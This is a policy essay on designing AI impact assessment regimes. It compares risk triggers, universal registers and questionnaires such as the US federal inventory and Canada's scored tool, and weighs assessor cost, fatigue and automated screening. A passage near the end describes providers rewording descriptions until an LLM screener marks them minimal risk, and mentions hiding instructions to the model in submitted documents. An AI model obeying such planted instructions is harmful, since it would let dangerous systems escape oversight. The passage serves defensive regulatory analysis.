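A fine deters evasion only if the organisation expects to pay it. If C is the cost of complying, p the chance that an authority detects and proves the evasion, and F the fine, a company that cares only about money will evade when

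C > p × F

If compliance would cost a provider €300,000 and the likely fine is €2 million, evasion loses money only if the chance of getting caught is above 15%. If an authority examines 30 of 1,000 exempted systems a year, the yearly chance is 3%, and the fine would have to exceed €10 million to deter evasion. Even over five years, the chance of at least one examination is only about 14%. New York's hiring law has both small fines and hardly any detection. More examinations, or better-targeted ones, are therefore worth more than a higher maximum fine, which courts may hesitate to impose.

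The other obstacle is that an authority has to prove intent before it can fine a provider for misclassifying a system to avoid the AI Act's rules. If the test is vague, the provider can nearly always answer that it read the law differently. Fining every mistake would avoid that problem, but it would push cautious companies to label everything high-risk, and the label would no longer help authorities find the dangerous systems.

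M-25-21 doesn't fine federal agencies, but it requires them to stop using a system that lacks the required safeguards. DHS published the safeguards for many of its high-impact uses months after the deadline. Anex-Ries asked in FedScoop what had been happening with those systems between April and July, but the inventory doesn't include that information.

Authorities could avoid arguments about intent by punishing failures that are easy to prove, such as having no written assessment dated before the first sale or giving an account of human review that the logs don't support. An authority could fine a provider at once for a missing or false record, but only correct a documented judgement that turned out to be wrong. The leniency for good-faith mistakes that BSA and the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry want would then be reasonable, because a company would have to produce evidence of its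 good faith.

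## Assessing everything: notifications, registers and universal questionnaires

An organisation evades a trigger by persuading somebody that it doesn't apply. A rule-maker can prevent this by putting the same duty on every deployment, or on every deployment in a broad category. Governments have tried duties as light as a short notice to a regulator and as heavy as a scored questionnaire, and some organisations write an impact assessment for every AI system they run.

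### Notices to data protection authorities

Before the GDPR, a 1995 EU directive required organisations to notify their national data protection authority before they began processing personal data by computer. *Practical Compliance Steps*, a legal guide, quotes the rule. One notice could cover several operations if they served the same purpose or related ones. Each notice named the organisation and described what it would do with the data, whose data it was, who would receive it and, in general terms, how the organisation would keep it secure.

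The duty had many exceptions, which varied between member states because each could exempt some kinds of processing. The Article 29 Working Party's *Advice paper on notification* (2011) describes countries that listed what was exempt and others that listed what organisations had to notify. Some countries exempted any organisation that had appointed a data protection officer. Eight countries charged a fee, from about €23 to €599.

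The European Commission calculated what this cost one company in the 2012 impact assessment for its data protection reform. A chain has its head office in one member state and franchised shops in 14 others. Five of the 15 countries exempt it. In the other ten, it pays a local lawyer in each country for four hours at €250 an hour, or €10,000 in all, plus €2,475 in fees. Legal advice makes up four-fifths of the €12,475 total. Companies still paid lawyers to find out how a duty meant for nearly everybody applied to them.

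National authorities received 552,840 new notifications in 2009. Five countries, Germany and Spain among them, supplied no figures, so the European Commission rounded the total up to 650,000. It assumed that each took a clerk four hours at €50 an hour:

650,000 × €200 = €130 million a year

Authorities examined only a small share of processing before it started. For 2009, they reported about 15,000 "prior checks" of processing that posed specific risks, or roughly one for every 37 notifications. The duty to notify was universal, but closer scrutiny was triggered by risk, and most notifications served mainly to list the processing.

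The European Commission also asked 383 small and medium-sized firms whether they had ever declared their processing. Of these, 112 said they had, 127 believed they did not need to, and 83 answered that they processed no personal data. Many of the 83 were probably wrong, since a firm that keeps a payroll or a customer list on a computer is processing personal data. Each firm was still classifying itself, by deciding whether it processed personal data.

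In the Article 29 Working Party's survey of 25 authorities, six found all the information in the notices useful and four found none of it useful. Authorities used the information mostly for inspections and audits, and they valued the details about purposes and kinds of data more than the descriptions of security. But the forms used broad categories and the answers were vague, so many authorities had to ask for more details. Organisations often forgot about a notice once they had sent it.

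The regulators saw that the form helped companies find out what data they held and helped authorities find out whom they were regulating. But they concluded that a public register was no longer a good way to inform individuals. After fifteen years of running a universal system, they favoured triggers, in the form of a list of risky kinds of processing that organisations would report in more detail. They did so even though some of them had a financial reason to keep the universal system, since fees supplied between 1.2% and 100% of the budgets of the authorities that received them.

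Legislators agreed, reasoning in recital 89 of the GDPR (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*) that notification was a burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". They put the effort into DPIAs for high-risk processing instead. Article 30 still makes most organisations keep their own record of what they do with personal data and show it to the regulator on request. This is less work for everyone, because the regulator reads only the records it wants. But outsiders can no longer see these records, and an authority can't ask for the records of a company it has never heard of.

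The notices were short, vague and sent once, and most led to nothing, so this history doesn't prove that covering everything fails. A register that somebody uses could do better.

### The US federal inventory

Federal agencies have to list their AI uses every year, under a 2020 executive order that Congress later turned into law. OMB's 2025 form has up to 23 fields for each use, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, who built it and whether it involves personally identifiable information. Nine more fields, such as those on testing, monitoring and appeals, apply only to high-impact uses already in full operation.

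Reports of the inventory's growth from 2024 to 2025 differ because they use 2024 totals from different dates. Government Executive calculated an increase of 105%, using a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings calculated 69%. In mid-January 2025 the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), announced more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies in *AI in Action*, but OMB was still processing submissions. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* lists 2,133 uses from 41 agencies as of 23 January. The later total is the right base, and the increase from 2,133 to the 2025 total of 3,611 is 69%.

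Even that overstates the growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. It had begun to list research uses that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. Some of the remaining increase probably also comes from changes in reporting. The Energy Department's list jumped in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research, fell the next year and then more than quadrupled. About 9% of the 2025 entries describe uses that agencies had already retired.

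OMB lists 20 common AI uses that agencies may certify in bulk, including transcribing meetings, sorting incoming email, summarising long reports, booking travel and unlocking phones by face recognition. An agency reports each use once, even if dozens of its offices do it. This keeps the reported list readable, since readers would learn little from thousands of entries about meeting notes.

Two of the 20 are "generating first drafts" of documents and generating code. A benefits office where staff use a chatbot to draft decisions could honestly think the first describes its work, and a software team with a coding agent could think the same of the second. The office should report the chatbot individually if its output is a principal basis for decisions on claims, so the high-impact test from the previous section determines whether the chatbot gets its own entry or is covered by a general line.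 The coding agent could be covered by a general line even if it can delete a database, unless the systems it changes make it high-impact. According to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies have each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, so one line can cover many different uses.

Entries can also be wrong. GAO compared the fiscal year 2022 inventories with the instructions and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Of the 20 agencies that reported any AI, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out the stage a system had reached or whether the public could see the entry. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. When the Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its next inventory as proof of improvement, GAO found that gaps remained.

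These are mostly clerical faults, and missing fields are much easier to spot than uses an agency never lists. GAO's comparison of entries with instructions was not designed to find such omissions, and Dutch experience suggests they can be the larger problem. The Netherlands has a national algorithm register where government bodies can publish their systems, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 5% of the 433 AI systems it counted were registered. Registration was not compulsory by law, which probably explains much of the difference from the US.

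Despite its faults, the inventory lets an overseer find uses that may lack a privacy assessment, which was impossible with the assessments alone. One field records whether a use involves PII, and another links to its PIA if the PIA is public. Anyone can filter the file for uses that involve PII but have no link, then ask the agency why. A missing link may have a good explanation, but asking takes a few minutes. The inspector general who criticised the Department of Homeland Security's location data purchases could not check this way.

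### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they use a system within its scope, and to publish the result. The directive covers "any system, tool or statistical model" that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment (Government of Canada, 2025). Because departments must answer the same questions for every such system, the questionnaire screens everything within that scope.

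The questions fall into 13 sections, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). They cover, in order, the project, the reasons for automation, the algorithm, the decision, the likely impact, the data, and safeguards for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. According to a 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the tool has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

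Each answer carries points. The risk questions add up to a raw impact score and the mitigation questions to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a share of the maximum raw score, sets one of four impact levels. The main duties at each level, as the directive stood after its 2023 revision, were these:

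| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside expert review | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | Up to 25% | None | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | Only a person | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | Above 75% | At least two | Only a person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

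Suppose the benefits office completes the questionnaire for its chatbot, with a maximum of 200 points for risk and 60 for mitigation. The claims concern people's income and the decisions are hard to reverse, so the raw score is 104, or 52%, which is level III. The office has 47 mitigation points, or 78%, which is too few for the deduction. The chatbot therefore stays at level III, and only a person may make the final decision.

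Then somebody in the office agrees to write one more procedure, and the mitigation score rises to 48, which is exactly 80%. The impact score falls to 104 × 0.85 = 88.4, or 44%, and the system drops to level II. That one extra mitigation point has removed the requirements for a human decision and for the department head's approval. The deduction is a reasonable reward for good safeguards, but the cutoff invites the behaviour seen in French firms near 50 employees. Universal coverage here has moved the trigger inside the form, where the people answering the questions can see how close they are to it.

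The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps organise work on Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The final score is also 30, so the safeguards evidently fell short of the 80% mark needed for a 15% deduction. The deduction would have lowered the score to 25.5, but the tool is at level I, the lowest level, with or without it. After a 20-page assessment, the department did not need an outside review, an analysis of how the tool affects different groups, or a notice to the public.

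Those 20 pages are public, and outsiders read them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses the published assessments to learn which algorithms Canada's immigration agency applies to clients' cases. A lawyer in a country that publishes information only on high-risk systems would not find the ones the agency had classed as minor.

Departments had published only about twenty assessments by early 2024, five years after the directive took effect. It is hard to say how many are missing, because the questionnaire by itself doesn't produce a list of the systems that should have one. Researchers had the same difficulty with New York's hiring law. If a department skips the questionnaire, the omission isn't visible unless a register shows that the system exists, so the lighter duty to register systems helps enforce the heavier duty to assess them.

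Scores from different years also may not be comparable. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that the Treasury Board's team had changed the criteria, requirements and scoring since the first version, and that the team calls the tool a work in progress. The changes may well be improvements, but a 30 from one year does not necessarily mean the same as a 30 from another. An early draft of the guidance, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, would have sent systems from level II upward to a central review board for approval. In the 2023 version, a department could run a level II system without special approval and approve its own level III systems. The government thus kept the initial assessment of every system but left departments to judge most of the results.

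### An assessment for every system in one organisation

The most demanding form of universal coverage requires an impact assessment for every AI system, and large organisations can impose it on themselves. Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard, published in 2022, requires its teams to complete one early in the development of each AI system. The team describes the intended uses, who could benefit or be harmed by each, and what could go wrong. It must review the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

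The last of these rules addresses a weakness in the AI Act, where replacing the model in a system that isn't high-risk usually triggers nothing. At Microsoft, a product whose use changes is due for another review, whatever its class. The company still selects Sensitive Uses for closer review, but only after someone has described each product.

NASA went almost as far. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had completed an impact assessment for every one of its AI uses, and that three had looked high-impact at first but did not meet the criteria after closer study. At ten working days each, NASA's 425 assessments would have occupied about 21 people for a year. They were probably much shorter, and so closer to screening.

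Universal assessment is easier to run inside a company than under a national law. Management can refuse to release a product until its assessment is finished, so it doesn't need inspectors to find missing ones, and it can rewrite a bad form in a week. But outsiders usually see only the totals. Microsoft publishes how many products it reviewed, but that number doesn't show how often a review changed a product.

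### What universal coverage buys

Supporters of universal coverage expect it to end arguments about triggers, reveal risks that no drafter thought of and leave a record for later checks. The third has the best evidence, from the reporters who caught HHS's downgrades and the Canadian lawyer who found the immigration agency's tools.

The evidence on unexpected risks is weaker, and depends on the form's questions. The US inventory would list the bed forecaster, which a trigger based on personal data or decisions about individuals would miss. But the question about potential impacts applies only to high-impact uses in operation, so nobody would have to record that a bad forecast leaves patients on trolleys. The entry would mention better bed planning, because the form includes a question about expected benefits. A single question for every use, such as "who is worse off if this is wrong and nobody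 notices?", would give an overseer a much better chance of spotting the danger.

Critics worry that people who must fill in a form for everything will do so without thinking. The notifications and the federal entries support this concern. But agencies were just as careless with the safeguard information required only for high-impact uses, so a trigger does not guarantee careful work either. In all these cases, few people read the answers and little happened to anyone who gave a poor one.

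Cost is a strong objection to deep assessments but a weak one to shallow assessments. The notification system cost companies only about €200 per notice, and legislators dropped it because they doubted that it provided much protection. A rule-maker who copies it with a cheaper form should expect the same result unless the answers are put to better use.

### What counts as AI, and as one deployment

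Each of these systems covers everything within some category but nothing outside it, so whoever defines that category is in effect setting a trigger. For the four test deployments, the boundaries fall in different places, assuming that a public body in the right country runs each one.

| Deployment | Notice under the 1995 directive | US inventory | Canadian questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | Yes, unless exempt | Own entry | Yes, if an applicant counts as a client |
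| Bed forecaster | No, it uses only daily totals | Own entry | No, it decides nothing about a client |
| Benefits chatbot | Perhaps only the old notice for claims | Own entry if high-impact, otherwise perhaps a bulk line | Yes, it supports a decision |
| Coding agent | Only if it handles personal data | Perhaps a bulk line | No |

The inventory comes closest to covering all four, but two of them may appear only within a bulk entry. Coverage also depends on how AI is defined. OMB has agencies use the definition in a 2018 defence law, and its further guidance in memorandum M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The EU's definition probably also excludes a hand-written points formula for housing applicants. Canada's directive would cover the same formula if a federal department used it to make decisions about clients, because the directive's scope depends on the decision,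 not the technique.

The line matters because an office can easily move a system across it without making the system safer. Suppose an analyst fits a statistical model to ten years of benefits decisions, rounds its weights to whole numbers and gives officials a one-page points table. The table will produce nearly the same results as the model, with the same bias against the same claimants. An office that wanted to avoid the inventory could arguably call the table a hand-written rule, even though it came from a learning system. Agencies can also be unsure in good faith whether software belongs in the inventory, as were the two that listed software and later removed it.

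Canada avoids that argument because its test doesn't depend on the type of technology, but it still has to decide what counts as an administrative decision. The benefits office would have the same argument about the chatbot as it might in Colorado, over whether a draft supports the decision or only puts it into words. The answer matters less in Canada, because an office that loses the argument has to complete a questionnaire rather than a full assessment.

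Deciding what counts as one deployment causes more trouble in practice. HHS notes that its entries "come in various sizes", and OMB defines a use as the "specific scenario" in which AI serves an agency's work, which can be read broadly or narrowly. If a department's 40 offices each use one chatbot for 30 kinds of task, an official could count one deployment (the product), 30 (the tasks) or 1,200 (each task in each office). If every deployment needed a two-hour screening, the department would spend two hours under the first count and 2,400 under the last, which is a year and a half of one person's work. The 2025 inventory holds 102 entries that use a version of Microsoft's Copilot, by Government Executive's count. That number depends as much on how agencies divide up their work as on how much they use the product.

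Trigger criteria give organisations a reason to split a system into parts that each look harmless. Requiring a form for every deployment gives them a reason to combine deployments instead, and a single entry for "general office assistant" can hide use in a benefits office among minor uses such as writing party invitations. An overseer who switches from triggers to universal coverage therefore has to start looking for entries that combine too much.

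The 1995 directive's unit, one purpose or several related purposes, is a sensible start because it is based on the use rather than the product. A workable rule would limit "related" by requiring a separate entry when the system affects a different group of people, feeds a different kind of decision, or has permission to change something the other uses can't. The benefits office and the party planners would then need two entries for one chatbot, while 40 offices that all summarise reports would share one. People would still disagree about borderline cases, but they would be discussing who could be harmed.

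How broadly a rule should define AI depends on how much work the definition triggers. An agency that mistakenly lists a spreadsheet formula as AI loses a few minutes and can delete the entry, so OMB's advice to "err on the side of inclusion" is right for a register. The same advice would waste a lot of time if each entry led to ten days of expert work. A rule-maker can therefore use a very loose definition of AI for the register and a stricter one for the questionnaire, as long as organisations must list a system before claiming that the questionnaire doesn't apply to it.

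## Budgeting assessors' time: cost and fatigue

A rule-maker who extends a duty to more deployments has to find people to carry it out. Official estimates of the cost of meeting the AI Act's requirements are about €10,000 per high-risk system. Industry groups estimate ten times that or more, largely because they count different things. Fatigue is also a problem, because reviewers who read hundreds of files with no problems tend to miss more of the flawed ones.

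### What the estimates count

The official figures date from 2021, when the European Commission published its impact assessment of the proposed Act. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises a supporting study that the think tank CEPS worked on. The Commission repeated the main figures in its 2025 staff document but admitted that it had no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not apply yet. The highest figures come from industry. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that argues for lighter rules, cites a study by the German AI Association.

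| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 impact assessment | Up to about €10,000 per high-risk system | Meeting the requirements, if the company already follows standard business procedures |
| 2021 impact assessment | €3,000–7,500 per system | Verification, for some high-risk systems |
| Supporting study | About €30,000 a year per product | Data, records, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |
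| A business association at a Commission meeting, 2025 | €100,000 per high-risk project | Compliance as a whole |
| German AI Association, 2025 | €300,000 a year, plus over €200,000 | Operating costs, plus certification |

The official estimates multiply working hours by a wage. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, objects that they assume €32 an hour, a rate that industry had called too low. At €32, €10,000 pays for about 310 hours, or eight weeks' work for one person, and €30,000 pays for about 23 weeks. If the hours are right but qualified staff cost twice as much, both costs double.

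Most of those hours go into building and documenting the system rather than examining it. An overseer's budget depends more on the cost of verification. *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion by the European Commission's internal review board, includes a cost table that gives auditors' rates of €1,000 to €2,000 a day. At those rates, €3,000 to €7,500 pays for 1.5 to 7.5 days. The ten working days assumed earlier for a full assessment are a little above that range.

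The largest disagreement is over the quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS (2021) estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explain that they left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. Ben Mueller included it in his critical study for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

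Each side may be right about different companies. A company pays this cost once, so a firm with 20 high-risk products might spend €13,000 on each, while a start-up with one product would have to recover all €260,000 from it. The same trigger can therefore add a minor expense for a large provider but lead a small one to leave the market.

The European Commission's 2012 impact assessment of its data protection reform estimated that a small data protection impact assessment would cost about €14,000, a medium one €34,500 and a large one €149,000. These were forecasts too, and measurements of how long assessments take are hard to find.

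### The cost of classifying

Deciding whether the rules apply usually costs far less than complying with them. The European Commission estimated that a provider needs 2.5 hours, worth €100, to register a system that it has exempted under the AI Act's filter. This includes reading the instructions but not making the legal judgement that the filter applies, which can take much longer in a borderline case. The Commission assumed that at most 1,485 companies a year would have to register such a system, so abolishing the duty would have saved at most €148,500 a year across the EU. The dispute over public registration was therefore about a tiny share of the savings the Commission expected from the AI amendments, which totalled at least €297 million.

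A light duty can be expensive when it covers everybody. The Act originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI sufficiently, whatever the risk of its systems. The European Commission assumed that this cost about 222,750 companies up to €1,000 each a year, or €223 million in total. It estimated the cost of all the duties on providers of high-risk systems, including verification, at €200 million to €600 million. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, 54% of those that answered the question reported extra costs because they were unsure what the staff duty required. In July 2026 the European Union softened that duty, so companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

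If each of those 222,750 companies used five AI systems and spent half an hour registering each one, at €40 an hour, the total would be about €22 million, a tenth of the estimate for staff training. Software can add to that cost. One company told the Commission in 2025 that tools to record and follow up its AI uses cost €20,000 to €30,000. A duty to register every AI system stays cheap only if a company can meet it with a spreadsheet and knows exactly what to write.

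### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Universal coverage lowers the share of seriously flawed deployments among those reviewers see. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, one in six of those the trigger flagged was seriously flawed, compared with one in twenty of the whole set. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

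Later work supports the finding outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test mammograms into the regular workflow of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed about 30% of the cancers, while radiologists who read the same test cases in a session where half showed cancer missed about 12%.

Two studies limit the conclusion. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones. Rarity probably changes mainly how much evidence people need before they report something, not how well they see, which fits Wolfe's later work. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, so some of the misses came from answering too fast.

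The effect probably transfers well to screening, where a reviewer goes through many similar forms quickly and usually finds nothing to worry about. It transfers less well to a full assessment, in which an expert spends days on one system, can return to earlier answers and talks to the people who run it. But an expert who has assessed 40 harmless office tools in a row may develop a similar habit and stop asking difficult questions about the next one.

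If assessors' miss rates followed Wolfe's figures, they would miss about 20% of the flawed deployments they examined under universal coverage of all 1,000, and about 13% under the trigger, which flags 230. They would then find 40 of the 50 flawed deployments under universal coverage and 35 under the trigger. The rarity of flaws alone would cut the advantage of universal coverage from ten deployments to five. Time is the bigger problem, since the same staff would have less than a quarter as long for each file if they examined every deployment.

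An overseer can measure the effect and partly correct it. Airports project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to keep staff alert and to count misses. An AI review office could add invented deployments with known faults to its queue, so that it could measure its catch rate instead of assuming one.

### Reports that stop informing

Reviewers also suffer when the people who send them files have a reason to send too many. Előd Takáts modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), using anti-money-laundering rules. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate.

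The model starts with a bank that knows more about its customers than the government does but can never be sure that a transaction is criminal. The government fines a bank that fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering. It cannot fine a bank for a poor judgement, because it cannot observe how suspicious the transaction looked at the time. So the bank compares the cost of a report with the expected fine for staying silent, and reports when

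q × d × F > c

Here q is the probability that the transaction is laundering, d is the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report. A higher fine leads the bank to file reports at a lower level of suspicion.

Suppose a report costs €100 and d is 10%. The bank handles 100 transactions that are each 20% likely to be laundering, 1,000 that are 2% likely and 98,900 that are 0.02% likely. Investigators can examine 500 reports and cannot tell which ones the bank considered most suspicious.

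| Fine | Bank reports if q is above | Reports | Laundering cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| €100,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 18 |
| €10 million | 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.3 |

With the highest fine, the government receives every transaction and learns nothing from the bank. The bank also has no reason to study its customers, since it will report them all. Takáts found that American data fitted the model. After fines rose in the early 2000s, banks filed far more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In practice, investigators can do some of the sorting themselves, so the real loss is smaller than in the table.

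The model applies poorly to the AI Act's high-risk category. An unnecessary report costs a bank very little, but a provider that wrongly labels its product high-risk takes on thousands of euros of work. The model fits a screening form better, because an official loses nothing by ticking "refer for full assessment" and might be blamed for not ticking it. If every official does this, the assessors still receive the full list of deployments, only later. Heavier penalties for evasion make sense where complying is expensive, but on a screening form they would encourage even more unnecessary referrals.

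An AI review office could copy Takáts's fee by requiring some effort from the sender of each referral, such as a half-page explanation of who could be hurt and how. It could also ask officials to rank their referrals, which would preserve the information that the bank's reports lost.

### Review boards under load

Evidence from people who review research and AI projects is thinner but points the same way. American ethics boards must approve most federally funded research on human subjects. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department concluded that they "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Iwaya and colleagues found across many studies that practitioners complain that PIAs become a formality. This complaint may have a similar cause, although those studies did not compare assessors with heavy and light workloads.

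A small universal scheme at Stanford University went better. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe a grant programme for AI research in which every applicant had to write about the project's risks to society, and a panel reviewed the statement before the money was released. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that the process had influenced their project's design, though they were judging their own work and the panel could withhold their money. A panel can read 41 proposals, so the result is weak evidence about an office that receives 3,000.

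Nobody seems to have measured how the catch rate of AI assessors changes with their caseload. An organisation that plants test cases could measure this within a year.

### When a trigger outgrows the assessors

The EU's medical device rules, which took effect in May 2021, are an example of a trigger expanding faster than the supply of assessors. Under the old rules, manufacturers could sell much medical software after checking it themselves. The new rules put software that informs diagnosis or treatment into a higher class, which requires a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products.

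Manufacturers of older devices all needed new certificates at the same time, and fewer notified bodies were approved than before. By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 legislators let many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 without a new certificate. The stricter rule therefore left many products under the old checks for years longer than planned. Software was only part of the workload, so its reclassification alone does not explain the shortage.

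The Commission proposed broad changes to the device rules in December 2025. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission considered the effect of the software classification rules. The shortage may also affect the authorities that oversee the bodies. The proposal does not specify what the bodies must know about AI, but Osborne Clarke concludes that these authorities may need their own expertise in software, AI, data science and cybersecurity.

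The AI Act has run into a similar delay before its main duties have started. The European Union admits in the preamble to its July 2026 amendment that delays to standards and to national frameworks for checking systems made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". In the survey of early adopters, a fifth expected their costs to rise by at least 80% without standards. The European Commission also warned that a shortage of approved bodies could delay products or force companies to look for a body in another member state.

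National authorities compete with companies for the same experts. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that its own AI Office would need 50 enforcement staff to oversee at least 230 systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more inside large platforms, and hundreds of smaller ones. Without the smaller ones, that is about seven systems per person. In the same document, the Commission estimated that up to 7,425 EU companies provide high-risk AI. At that ratio, supervising one system per company would take more than 1,000 people, while the estimate in the 2021 cost table was one to 25 staff per member state, or at most 675 in total. Simple systems need less attention than a major chatbot, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but the authorities will probably be able to examine only a fraction of high-risk systems closely.

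### Letting AI do the screening

AI tools could do much of this reading. A language model can go through thousands of descriptions in a day without fatigue, but its accuracy is an open question.

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a tool on 339 short descriptions of invented systems. The tool looks up relevant articles of the AI Act and then assigns each system to one of four risk levels.

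| True level | Descriptions | Share the tool recognised | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The tool found 76 of the 86 high-risk systems. It placed most of the minimal-risk systems too high, usually in the limited-risk group, where the main duties are to inform users. That error wastes little expert time. If an office screened 1,000 real systems, 100 of them high-risk, and the tool's error rates stayed the same, the tool would label about 150 as high-risk, 60 of them wrongly, and miss 12. Staff would have about 850 fewer files to read closely.

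The tool ran on a small open model, so a version using one of the much stronger models now available would probably beat these figures. Human practitioners also struggled with the Act's categories. But the test was easier than real work in one respect. A language model wrote the descriptions from the text of the Act, with the intended risk level in its instructions, so they tend to contain the features that decide the answer. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino et al., 2025) came closer to real conditions, though its 120 technical documents were invented and described fictional systems. Legal experts judged the documents for compliance with the Act, and the strongest models' ratings came close to theirs.

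Neither test measures whether a tool finds dangerous deployments. A tool that applied the Act perfectly would not classify the bed forecaster as high-risk, because it isn't on the list. To catch it, an office would have to ask the model a different question, such as who gets hurt if the forecast is wrong, and then check the answers against deployments that later caused harm. A model also can't find what a description omits. If an agency deletes the sentence explaining that software ranks reports about children, the model has no more information than a human reader.

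Automated screening also adds a risk of shared errors. If two reviewers each miss 12% of high-risk systems independently, only about 1.4% will get past both. But two offices that use the same model will tend to miss the same systems, so a second check adds little, and one blind spot can affect every authority that buys the tool. Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

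Applicants can also tailor their descriptions to the tool. A provider with access to the same model, or a similar one, can reword its description until the model classifies the system as "minimal risk". If a high-risk system has a 12% chance of slipping through with each wording, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.88^10, or 72%. The provider can do this without lying, by choosing the vaguest wording that passes. A dishonest provider could hide instructions to the model in the document.

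The same technology also makes assessments easier to write. An office can ask a chatbot for a 20-page impact assessment and submit it without thinking about the system. In Takáts's terms, the cost of a report falls towards zero, so reviewers should expect more reports and longer ones. They would find these harder to dismiss than the old two-line answers, because fluent text no longer shows that anyone did the work.

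A screening form should ask for information that a chatbot can't supply from general knowledge, such as last month's logs, the system's actual permissions, the vendor contract, and the name of an employee who will answer questions. A model can then compare this information with the applicant's description and the vendor's advertisements, and pass any contradictions to a person. This is a better use of the model than having it judge the description alone, because the applicant would have to falsify several records to pass off a false description.

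## Combining the two: screen all, assess some, sample the rest

An overseer can also screen every deployment quickly and send experts to those that look worst, instead of relying on a trigger or spreading experts thinly over all of them. Which of these three approaches finds the most flaws depends on how long an expert needs to find one and how well a quick screen predicts where the flaws are.

### An invented office with 8,000 hours

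The following example is invented, and its numbers are separate from those in the earlier examples. An office oversees 1,000 deployments. Of these, 80 are seriously flawed, but nobody knows which. Its assessors have 8,000 hours a year, the working time of five people. If a deployment has a flaw, an assessment lasting h hours finds it with probability

d(h) = 1 − exp(−h/24.85)

The formula assumes that an assessor who has not yet found a flaw has the same chance, about 4%, of finding it in each further hour. The constant, 24.85 hours, sets how hard flaws are to find. With this value, a 40-hour assessment finds 80% of flaws and an 8-hour one finds 27.5%, so five times the hours finds about three times as many flaws.

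A trigger flags 48 of the flawed deployments (60%) and 138 of the sound ones (15%). Assessors spend 40 hours on each of these 186 deployments, 7,440 hours in total, and find about 38 flaws. Under universal coverage, they spend 8 hours on each of the 1,000 deployments and find 22 flaws.

Now suppose that the office first spends one hour screening each deployment, and that this flags 64 of the flawed ones (80%) and 110 of the sound ones (12%). The office can then spend the remaining 7,000 hours assessing the 174 flagged deployments, at about 40 hours each, and it finds about 51 flaws. An hour of screening can flag 80% of flawed deployments, while an hour of assessment finds only 4% of flaws, because the screener doesn't have to find the flaw itself. For example, a screener can notice in a few minutes that a system scores benefit claimants, but showing that it scores some of them unfairly may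 take a week.

The last column of the table covers evasion. It assumes that a third of the flawed deployments that would have been flagged are missed because their owners describe them in a way that avoids the flag.

| Design | Assessments | Hours each | Flaws found, of 80 | Flaws found with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 186 | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| Universal coverage | 1,000 | 8 | 22 | 22 |
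| Screening, then assessment | 174 | 40 | 51 | 34 |

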